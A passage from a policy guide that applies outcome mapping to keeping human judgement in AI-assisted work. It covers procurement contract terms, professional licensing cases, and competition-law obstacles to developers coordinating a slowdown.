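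A buyer that makes human review an award criterion, one of the things bids are scored on, may not get it. Suppose the procurement office gives 60 points for price and 40 for quality, with full marks on price for the cheapest bid and a proportionate score for the others. One company asks £1 million for software with the screens and logs that radiologists need to check its results. Another asks £800,000 for software without them. The first scores 48 for price and 36 for quality, and the second scores 60 and 26, so the second wins by 86 points to 84. With 50 points each for price and quality, the first would win by 85 to 82.5. If the office had made the screens and logs a minimum requirement, it would have got them whatever the weights, because it would have rejected any bid without them.

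Contract terms determine what the buyer can do once the software is in use. OMB requires contracts that let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter, on test data the vendor cannot see. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further with a clause on large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, vendors must give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability, along with a summary of the steps a system records as it works. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may stop using a model at any time, and that vendors have seven days to report changes that materially weaken its safeguards. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*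 (2026) warns contractors that they may be responsible even for a model that another company controls.

The notice requirement would help with delegation by software update, which the lenders' register was meant to catch. But the clause gives agencies the means to oversee a model without requiring anyone to use them. A vendor could meet all its obligations to an agency where nobody has pressed the override button for a year.

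Audit rights have a similar gap. Under the EU clauses, a buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. A supplier that fails to fix defects in time is in default. These rights are strong, but they cover only the supplier's conduct. Whether a hospital's radiologists still read the scans depends on its managers, and the clauses don't let anyone audit them.

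Exit terms mostly deal with dependence on one vendor. OMB wants agencies to be able to take their data and models elsewhere, and to get the knowledge they need to switch. A hospital with these rights could move from one scan-reading system to another within weeks, yet have no radiologist left who could read a chest scan unaided. To protect that skill, a contract would have to cover the hospital's staffing and practice as well as the software.

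At renewal, the buyer can ask whether it still wants the system. OMB suggests that agencies decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as a change in cost, in the agency's needs or in the model's performance. A hospital whose staff had stopped noticing the software's mistakes might see no change in any of these.

### Whether buyers use these powers

The best evidence on federal buyers comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, and 44 contracts and agreements that those agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. It found obstacles that agencies face when buying AI, but it did not choose the purchases to represent federal buying as a whole. All of them predate OMB's memorandum, so they are not evidence of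 whether it works.

One obstacle is that a buyer may not have chosen AI. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. Tight deadlines are another obstacle. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency needed an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, and could not meet their deadlines with a new contract. They used an existing contract, which limited the terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they had struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical experts.

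GAO also found that the four agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four accepted its recommendation to change this. An outcome journal would record some of these lessons, and the research institute could offer to share its journal with the procurement office.

City governments have even less expertise. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. A full purchase involved a published request, scored proposals and a negotiated contract, but many AI purchases skipped these steps. Staff could acquire free tools, or tools priced under a set limit, on their own authority, and cities could "piggyback" on a contract that another government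 had signed. In both cases the city usually accepted the vendor's terms unchanged.

Even negotiated contracts could be poor. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before any harm was known. But three of the seven cities had set up a separate review for AI, which can also cover free tools, and many had borrowed contract language from a coalition of local governments. Johnson and colleagues found mostly large cities through personal contacts, so smaller cities probably do less.

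There are no comparable figures on the EU clauses. The lawyer Wall writes in an opinion piece, *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, that the clauses are quickly becoming a source of good practice for private companies, but does not show how many companies use them.

Some delegation falls outside all of these rules because the buyer never buys the AI. OMB excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the GSA clause excludes models in a contractor's internal or back-office systems. If a ministry hires a consultancy to assess grant applications and the consultancy decides to have AI do it, ministry staff may believe that people are still reading the applications. OMB asks agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose such use. A team could make this disclosure requirement an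 early marker, since the buyer only has to add one sentence to the tender.

Buyers have also pushed in the opposite direction. The first draft of the GSA clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March with a provision, quoted in Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of its vendor's discretionary policies. A developer that told its model to decline certain decisions and pass them to a person could have been in breach. By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had dropped a related licence to use the systems for "any lawful Government purpose", after heavy criticism from industry. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the US government buys so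 much that its requirements can affect how companies build their products. Those requirements change with the government of the day, so a programme that relies on one large buyer is exposed to those changes.

### An outcome challenge and seven markers for procurers

In this illustration, the research institute runs the programme and the regional procurement office is its boundary partner.

> The programme intends to see procurement officers who decide, before they invite bids, which judgements must stay with hospital staff, and who hold every bidder to that decision. They budget for the time staff spend on review. They test whether staff catch the software's mistakes and publish the results. They keep hospitals able to work without the software, and end contracts that have made this impossible. When another region buys a cheaper system with no human review, they keep their own terms and try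 to persuade that region to adopt them.

Expect to see procurement officers:

1. asking radiologists, before they write a specification, which decisions the software would take over
2. requiring suppliers to disclose any AI that they add to a product or use in delivering a service

Like to see procurement officers:

3. making human review a minimum requirement for every bidder, instead of a feature that earns points
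4. putting the cost of radiologists' reading time into the budget for the contract
5. testing each year whether staff catch planted mistakes, as well as whether the software works

Love to see procurement officers:

6. declining to renew a contract because staff can no longer do the work without the software
7. agreeing common minimum terms with the procurement offices of other regions

The first two go little beyond what OMB already recommends to US agencies. The fifth needs the hospitals' consent because it tests their staff. The seventh matters most for competitive delegation. Hospitals in one region may all keep their radiologists and still look slow compared with hospitals in the next region. A shared standard removes that comparison among its signatories, though a private clinic that hasn't signed could still advertise faster results.

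The institute should rate whether officers write a requirement separately from what they do with it. An officer who copies the EU clauses into a contract but leaves the annexes blank technically meets the third marker. The journal entry should record who filled in the oversight annex and what they wrote.

### What professional bodies control

A professional body can change its members' work by writing standards of practice, deciding who gets a licence, setting the training members need to get and keep one, and disciplining members or removing their right to practise. Where the law lets only licensed people do something, such as sign an audit report, the body also affects who may sign and what the signature means.

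A professional body's powers over its members reach people inside many competing firms. A hospital that wants to stop having radiologists read normal scans might find that no radiologist will sign the reports, because each would risk losing their licence. This protects members who want to refuse but fear for their jobs. The body has no power over a company that sells results directly to patients without using a member.

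Some professions already have standards for using other people's models. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, US actuaries who rely on a model built by someone else should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, general operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and should disclose their reliance if they cannot find out enough. This is more than signing off requires, but an actuary could understand a model well and still never question a particular result.

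### Three cases from practice

US federal courts require a lawyer to sign every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that the filing's claims have a basis. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, one New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and a colleague signed the resulting document, which cited court decisions that did not exist. The judge found that the colleague had not read any of the cases he cited, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they kept defending the citations after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

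The American Bar Association followed with Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI they use, and that how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because states set the binding rules. In England, the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations together in June 2025. In one, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It said that guidance alone was not enough and that leaders of the profession had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it.

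Enforcement works here because opposing lawyers look up the citations. A lawyer who signed an unread brief whose citations all happened to be correct would probably never be caught, even though the client would have received no more of the lawyer's judgement than the plaintiff did in Mata v. Avianca.

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system picked out claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine claims. The system was a simple matching program, so it did not take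 advanced AI to turn the doctors' signatures into a formality.

California has since passed Senate Bill 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored and which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. Because the law specifies what the reviewer must do, it offers more protection than requiring only a signature. It also binds every health insurer under the state's law, so insurers don't fall behind competitors by giving their doctors time to review cases carefully. The law is still hard to enforce, since a regulator would need records of what the doctors opened and for how long.

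Auditors can be disciplined for skipping required work even if nobody proves that the accounts were wrong. US standards require the partner in charge to supervise an audit of a listed company, and a second reviewer to approve the report before its release. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with failing to follow these standards in work that fed into more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied papers from earlier audits and changed the dates, and the files recorded planning meetings and reviews that had never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to a permanent ban on practising before the SEC, which did not need to show that any client's accounts were false. The case did not involve AI, but a professional body could treat a radiologist who signs unread scans in the same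 way.

### Keeping the signature and keeping the judgement

A rule that requires a licensed person to approve a result keeps a human signature, but keeping human judgement means requiring that person to form a view of the case that could differ from the software's. Professional bodies and legislators under pressure to respond to AI are likely to choose the signature rule because it is much easier to write and check.

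Signature rules give the signer a reason to read, and the strength of that reason depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose that reading a brief properly takes $100 worth of a lawyer's time, and that one unread brief in 1,000 leads to a fine of $5,000, the amount in *Mata*. The expected fine is $5, so the fine alone would not make reading worthwhile. If the penalty were the loss of a licence worth $500,000, the expected loss would be $500, and reading would be worthwhile. Embarrassment and conscience also count, but as software makes fewer visible mistakes, the chance of getting caught falls and the signature has less effect.

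A team that wants to know which of the two a rule has preserved can look for different things.

| What an observer looks at | Only the signature remains | Judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Short and nearly constant | Longer for difficult cases |
| Refusals to sign | Almost none, even when tests show that the software errs | Some, mostly in cases that turn out to be doubtful |
| Conversation about a past case | The member repeats the software's result | The member can say what would have changed the decision |
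| A day without the software | Work stops | Work goes on more slowly |
| A rise in volume | Each member signs more | Managers add members or accept delay |

Written reasons are not in the table because they have become poor evidence. AI can produce a paragraph of case-specific reasoning for every file in seconds, and a busy member can sign it without reading it. A short conversation about a case that an inspector picks at random is harder to fake. Time spent on a file is a useful warning sign but can mislead, since an experienced radiologist may need only seconds for a clearly normal scan, and a long time may only mean that the file was left open.

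The last row is probably the most informative. When volume rises and the number of signatories does not, either the cases have become easier or people are reading less of each one. A professional body that asks its members each year how many results they signed, and how many hours they had to do it, would see this across the profession before any error came to light.

### An outcome challenge and seven markers for a professional body

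In the earlier example, the radiologists' association ran its own programme. Here it is the boundary partner of an invented patients' charity, which has a seat on the association's standards committee.

> The programme intends to see a radiologists' association that knows which judgements its members still make. It trains and examines radiologists both with and without software, and limits how many reports one person may sign. Its inspectors check that members can and do disagree with the software. It disciplines members who sign without reading, and supports those who refuse to. It gives up tasks to which its members add nothing. When clinics elsewhere stop using radiologists, it keeps its standard and asks the regulator to apply it to everyone.

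Expect to see the association:

1. publishing a list of the results that a member must read before signing
2. collecting figures each year on how many results members sign and how much time they have

Like to see the association:

3. examining trainees on scans that they read without software
4. setting a daily limit on the results that one member may sign
5. asking members, during inspections, to explain results that they signed months earlier

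Love to see the association:

6. disciplining a member for signing unread results that turned out to be correct
7. giving up a task reserved for its members after tests show that they add nothing to the software

The charity's markers for the association are largely the association's own strategies for its members, as in the linked maps of the Zimbabwean teacher-training project. The charity would see what the association asks of radiologists, but only indirectly what radiologists do.

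A professional association can easily discipline the wrong person. A junior radiologist who signs 400 scans in a day may be working to a target that a manager set. If the manager is also a member, the association can discipline both, and the charity should record which of them the association pursues. If the manager is not a member, but an accountant, for example, the association can only write to the hospital or withdraw its approval for training there, in which case the hospital would lose its trainees.

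### Who pays for the judgement

Buyers usually want cheaper services, and AI is one way to get them. The White House (2025) presented OMB's memorandum as a way to close a widening gap in federal AI adoption and to spend taxpayers' money efficiently. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that cost was central to their decisions, and one described her role as looking after residents' tax money. A procurement officer who pays for human review that the software seems not to need may have to defend the expense to an auditor.

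A buyer that cannot work without a product has little power over its price. OMB already tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor, so an officer can argue for keeping skilled staff in terms that the finance department accepts. But competition between two vendors would also keep prices down, without any radiologists. Hospitals could preserve radiologists' judgement at lower cost by having them read only a sample of scans. Suppose software clears 30,000 scans a year as normal, and a radiologist needs five minutes per scan and costs £100 an hour. Reading every scan would take 2,500 hours and cost £250,000, while reading a random tenth would take 250 hours and cost £25,000. The sample would miss most individual errors, but it would keep radiologists in practice and show whether the software was getting worse. Whether that is enough depends on how harmful a missed error is,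 and the hospitals and the association would need to agree on what is acceptable.

Critics fairly accuse professions of protecting their own incomes. In a 2013 study, the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that occupational licences in the United States were associated with about 18% higher wages, and other estimates are lower but still positive. The California Medical Association's support for the 2025 law is consistent with concern for both patients and income, since its members gain when insurers find it harder to refuse payment for their work. Associations have a strong incentive to describe concern for income as concern for patients.

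Self-interest helps to predict which rules a profession will choose, though it doesn't settle whether those rules are good. A senior member who owns a practice does best under a signature rule, because software does the work and the practice still collects the fee for each signature. Members without their own practice may do better under a rule that keeps judgement, because somebody has to be employed to do the reading. A profession run by its senior members will therefore tend to keep the signature. The charity can test an association's motives by looking for rules that cost its members money. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, for example, lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, and it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee when AI has made the work much quicker. Giving up a reserved task would be a stronger sign, which is why that marker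 is in the last group.

The hardest objection is that such rules can leave clients and patients worse off. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer gains nothing from a rule that only a lawyer who has read the whole file may advise them, when they could have used a cheap AI service that is right most of the time. Waiting three weeks for a radiologist to confirm a normal scan is also a burden on patients. They bear that burden themselves, while everyone benefits from keeping people able to make these decisions, including those who never need a scan.

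Letting clients waive the human review for a discount would bring the competition back. If most patients chose the faster result, a clinic that kept its radiologists would lose customers, as the second lender did. A professional body could instead require human review only for decisions that are serious and hard to reverse, and leave routine ones to software. It could also ask for public money to pay for the reading, which would put the cost on the people who benefit. The money would come from the procurement office's budget in the scan example, and from legal aid in the case of legal advice.

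For some tasks neither remedy will be enough, and the clients' objection should take priority. If software gives good advice on a simple tenancy dispute to people who would otherwise have none, a professional body that blocks it makes them worse off to preserve a skill that lawyers could practise on other cases.

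## Influencing partners who are unwilling or cannot move alone

Once a team has agreed on its outcome challenges, the changes it hopes to see in its partners' behavior, it fills in a strategy map for each one to decide how to encourage that change. The map is easiest to use with partners who lack money, skills or contacts. Lenders and AI developers may have all of these, but some do not want to change, and others would like to but expect to lose business unless their rivals change too.

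### The strategy map

The map is a grid. The top row holds strategies that act on the partner itself, and the bottom row holds those that act on its environment. The three columns separate causal, persuasive and supportive strategies. A causal strategy delivers something, such as a grant to the partner or a new rule that applies where the partner works. Persuasive strategies are meant to give people new ideas or skills, through training for the partner's staff or radio and publications for a wider audience. Supportive strategies build lasting relationships. A mentor might guide the partner until it can manage alone, or several partners might form a network and help each other.

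Earl and colleagues hold that a programme has primary control over and responsibility for the consequences only when it uses causal strategies. A programme that pays for an internet connection can make sure the connection works, but if it trains people to use the connection, they decide whether to do so.

In the workshop, each participant writes down seven to ten strategies, and pairs then choose the best five. While the group discusses them, the facilitator sorts them into the grid without showing it, then reveals it at the end so that people can see where they have concentrated their efforts. Some cells may stay empty, and Earl and colleagues expect one or two strategies to dominate. The facilitator can also ask what obstacles the partner faces, which is the most important question for competitive delegation.

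The map below is an illustration for the invented federation of small businesses, whose boundary partners are lenders.

| | Causal | Persuasive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the lenders | Pay for a yearly test with planted files | Train officers to judge a file before they see the system's score | Send a retired credit manager each month to help a lender keep its register |
| Aimed at their environment | Run a group loan scheme for members, open only to lenders whose officers read refusals | Publish a guide to which lenders have a person read refusals | Hold a quarterly meeting where an independent auditor compares lenders' review figures |

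The loan scheme directly changes how much a lender earns if it drops its officers. The guide might too, if small businesses use it to choose a lender. The rest of the map helps lenders who have already decided to keep their officers.

A rule from the financial regulator would probably change lenders' earnings far more than the loan scheme, and would belong in the same cell. But the federation can only try to persuade the regulator to write that rule, which makes the regulator another boundary partner with its own outcome challenge and strategy map. Earl and colleagues' point about control therefore holds only for whoever has the power to set the terms. With competitive delegation, much of a partner's environment consists of other organisations' decisions, so a programme may have least power in the cell where it most needs to act.

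### Partners who do not want to change

Earl and colleagues ask that partners agree to their progress markers, and write that no successful development programme tries to change its partners in ways they do not want. They were writing for aid agencies, whose partners often depend on them for money, so there the rule protects the weaker side. A six-person research institute that wants a frontier developer to change is weaker than its partner. If the institute dropped every marker the developer disliked, the developer would decide its own limits.

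In 2006 Ben Ramalingam, a member of the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, asked the others how to get political leaders to accept that their own behaviour needed to change. ODI's digest records several answers. Fred Carden, who co-wrote the manual, suggested asking how a high-level group could change its system, which makes the question less personal. Jan Van Ongevalle had run a workshop in which donors and ministry administrators clarified their roles and ended up with their own outcome map. In eastern Indonesia, Petra Karetji's programme won over a few senior, respected figures, who influenced its partners and sat on its advisory board. Julius Nyangaga described a Kenyan dairy project that reached policymakers through supporters in local government and civil society.

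Clarifying roles helps when nobody is sure who decides. This is often true of developers, whose safety frameworks tend to leave it unclear who has the final say. A lender's executives, however, know that they set the target time for answering applicants. Respected allies might get the federation a meeting with those executives, but they could not replace the customers a lender would lose.

Enrique Mendizabal recommended pilot projects because evidence of action is harder to contest than evidence of opinion. One lender could run a pilot to find out how many mistakes its officers catch and what that costs. But if its rivals kept answering within a minute, the lender might also find that human review drives customers away. Mendizabal also recommended influence through peers, citing Peru's tendency to copy Chile's economic policy. Lenders copy each other too, but under competitive delegation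 they copy the decision to drop their officers.

He also advised teams to "smuggle" the method in, and to talk about changes in "the way we do things" instead of behaviour change. Leaving out the jargon does no harm, but keeping the markers secret might, because a lender that found out the federation had been rating it against a hidden list would have good reason to stop sharing its figures. Outsiders can still rate an unwilling company openly, as researchers did when they scored developers' voluntary commitments from published documents. The federation could do the same for a lender that refused to take part.

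These replies are practitioners' accounts of their own projects. They mostly concern donors and ministries, which would not have lost customers by agreeing to change.

Later practice has gone further than the manual's rule on consent. In 2009, Jones and Hearn drew on case studies from six countries and found that the method suits work that tries to influence policy. In a Zimbabwean case, openly questioning donor representatives at monitoring meetings helped to balance unequal power. ODI's digest reports that members also found the method useful for advocacy, because it makes campaigners specify who should change and how. Advocates often target people who have not agreed to anything. A team can reconcile this with the manual by negotiating markers with partners who share its aim and publishing its own markers for those who don't. It can then try to influence whoever has authority over the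 opponents, since a regulator, for example, can fine a lender without the lender's consent.

Asking managers privately whether they would welcome a rule for every lender tests the diagnosis and also helps separate partners who cannot move alone from those who are unwilling. Unwilling managers can still pretend to be stuck, because saying "we would if the others did" commits them to nothing. Their lobbying is better evidence. If the regulator proposes the rule and the lender's trade association fights it, the team should reconsider whether the lender is really stuck.

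### What it takes to change a rival's choice

In the first lending example, each lender gained 2 million a year by dropping its officers. Suppose two firms compete harder than that and earn these invented annual profits, in millions.

| | Rival keeps human review | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps human review | 10 | 5 |
| This firm drops it | 13 | 8 |

Each firm earns 3 million more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 million each, although they would each earn 10 million if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause alone shows a company declining to risk holding back while its rivals do not.

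Now suppose the federation's training makes managers value human review for its own sake, as if it earned them an extra 1 million. Keeping review is then worth 11 million to a firm if its rival keeps it and 6 million if its rival drops it. Dropping review is worth 13 million and 8 million in the same cases, so both firms still drop it. The managers' new values might be sincere, and a survey would detect them, but people would read no more files than before.

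Persuading one firm more strongly could leave it worse off. If its managers valued review at 4 million, they would keep it whatever the rival did. The rival would drop review, and the persuaded firm would earn 5 million, less than if the federation had left it alone. Its owners would probably replace the managers.

A penalty for dropping review, like exclusion from the public agency's loan scheme in the earlier example, changes a firm's choice once it exceeds what the firm gains by dropping review, here 3 million. With a penalty of 4 million, both firms keep review, earn 10 million and never pay the penalty. Firms that are stuck should want such a penalty, since each would earn 2 million more than it does now. Persuasion still helps a little, because if managers already value review at 1 million, any penalty above 2 million is enough.

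A buyer can impose the penalty by refusing to deal with firms that drop review. Suppose that losing all its business would cost a firm 10 million, and losing part of it would cost proportionately less. Exclusion then costs the firm more than 3 million only if the buyer accounts for over 30% of its business. If the federation's loan scheme brings a lender 12% of its business, exclusion costs it 1.2 million, which is too little. If a public agency that brings in another 20% set the same condition, a lender that dropped its officers would lose 3.2 million, which is just enough.

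These thresholds assume that the buyer always finds out. A buyer that would notice only half the time would need over 60% of the firm's business. Terms that look strict therefore need supporting evidence, such as logs that show whether officers opened the files.

The table also covers only one year, and firms that compete every year can sometimes keep a promise without any penalty for breaking it. A firm that drops review gains 3 million in the first year. If its rival then drops review too, both earn 8 million a year from then on, 2 million less than if both had kept it. These losses outweigh the gain if the firm values each year's profit at 60% or more of the previous year's, as most healthy firms probably do. But if the rival takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 77%. A lender that has had a bad year may not be able to look that far ahead, and in a market of 40 lenders,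 one that drops review may expect the others not to notice or not to respond.

The federation's quarterly meeting may therefore matter more than its place in the supportive column suggests. If lenders see each other's review figures within three months, a lender gains very little by secretly dropping review.

### Joint markers

The manual groups partners by type, which does not suit rivals. The federation's lenders count as one type, so they would all share one set of markers. If one of two lenders kept its officers and the other dropped them, a team that averaged its ratings would record partial success. Yet the lender that kept them would be earning 5 million and preparing to give them up too.

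A joint marker describes something that a group does together and no member can do alone. In this illustration, the federation could add three to its set for lenders:

- Expect to see lenders agreeing on what counts as reading a refusal.
- Like to see every lender in the region giving its review figures to the same auditor each quarter.
- Love to see lenders asking the regulator together for a common rule, with none of them dropping its officers while the regulator decides.

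The easiest marker comes first because lenders give up almost nothing by adopting a shared definition, and they need one before they can compare figures. In ODI's digest, Kaia Ambrose similarly recommends helping people in partnerships see that they depend on each other, then starting with small collective actions.

The team has to decide in advance how many lenders must take part. If the market has only two, both must. In a larger market, the group might hold together if a few small lenders stayed out, but not if a large one stayed out and advertised instant answers. The team could, for example, require the participation of lenders that together account for 90% of the region's lending, and revise that figure if customers moved to lenders outside the group. It should also keep the individual markers for each lender, because the joint markers would not show which lender left first.

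### Developers asking to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Days later, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

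The call spread the following month to developers' staff, who signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), describes every company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of understating the danger.

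thezvi cites a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed the letter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These are small minorities, but they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. A team should therefore record the letter as an action by both companies as well as by their employees.

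The letter fits the game well, since the signatories say they might want to slow down together but cannot do it alone. It is weak evidence that they would actually slow down, because signing is easy. OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer complicates the claim that no developer can risk stopping alone. It suggests that a company can bear a short pause, but it is weak evidence that one could bear a lasting change.

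Outside pressure had achieved less. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. But some developers may have disagreed with the letter, which would also explain their inaction.

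In September 2026 Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out three steps. The first was the pledge on embedded evaluators. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the second, in which developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. A model that showed a dangerous capability might have to pass alignment tests before its developer could continue. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the extent to which they use AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic governments.

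A shared limit on using AI to improve AI comes close to remedying the competitive delegation of research to AI. The hypothetical government AI institute could make it a joint marker, such as "developers are keeping to a common limit on the share of research that AI leads". To meet the institute's existing marker, a developer has to keep its own limit after a rival has dropped one, which would be much harder.

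The response to the essay was more enthusiastic than specific. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A developer that did so could keep handing its research to AI as fast as before, and a joint marker that counted only releases would not show it.

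Companies let evaluators in first, because each could do so without waiting for a rival. A slowdown, which depended on rivals, met legal obstacles and opposition from the president. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

### Competition law

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted governments only to permit the talks, not to take part. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing products could look like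 one of these.

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test, and others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and highest under a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back another's products. The federation's quarterly meeting could raise the same problem, because it also uses an auditor to help rivals follow a common plan.

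Rivals can keep a promise over several years only if each can see what the other does and respond. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defecting also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. A better-designed pause may therefore strengthen the case against the companies.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Professional bodies face this risk as well as developers. A US radiologists' association that limited how many results a member could sign each day might be accused of restricting supply. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger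 is a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

Several reforms could reduce the risk. In February 2026, US competition agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry because it thinks such collaboration can strengthen competition in AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Europe has fewer options, according to Constantin, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

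Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that obliges developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. When he wrote in June 2026, he saw no sign that one was imminent. A law also suits the game, because it can impose the penalty that persuasion cannot. Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. For the lenders, the safest joint marker is also the request to the regulator, because US law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together.

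### Opponents of a slowdown

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel. It says that rules an established company can afford would crush newcomers and might also hold back the open models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public.

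The game cannot refute the cartel charge, because both firms earn more when they hold back together, which is also why firms form cartels. The table leaves out the customers, whom competition law exists largely to protect. If two lenders agreed to keep their officers, applicants would wait two days longer but have a person read their file, and some would not want that exchange. It therefore helps that the federation represents the borrowers, who can say whether the delay is worth it. Talks between developers have no such representative, which is a reason for governments or the public to take part in them and not merely permit them.

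Amodei's preference for regulation counts somewhat against the cartel charge, since a cartel would normally prefer to have no regulator. But a large company could still favour rules that suit it. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported limits that applied only to the most capable models, leaving smaller competitors free to catch up.

Other opponents of a slowdown worry about its economic cost. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the value of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people outside the AI industry. It also reports fears that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down alone.

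Even if a US penalty kept two firms from dropping review, a Chinese competitor not bound by US law could still drop it and take their customers. How much this matters depends on the market. Lenders to small businesses in one region mostly answer to the same regulator, so a single rule could cover nearly all of them. A rule for frontier developers would need another government to adopt something similar, and each government would want proof that the other was enforcing it.

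## Recording change and judging contribution

Once a programme is under way, its team has to find out whether its partners are changing and whether the programme contributed. Earl and colleagues provide three journals for tracking changes, and ask only for a logical argument linking those changes to the programme.

### The three journals

The team keeps an outcome journal for each type of boundary partner it has decided to follow. The invented entry below concerns one of the federation's markers for lenders.

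| Part of the journal | Entry for March to May |
|---|---|
| Progress marker | Lenders are logging, for every refusal, whether an officer opened the file |
| Rating | Medium: 13 of 20 lenders, up from 9 |
| Change | Four lenders switched on logging in their scoring software |
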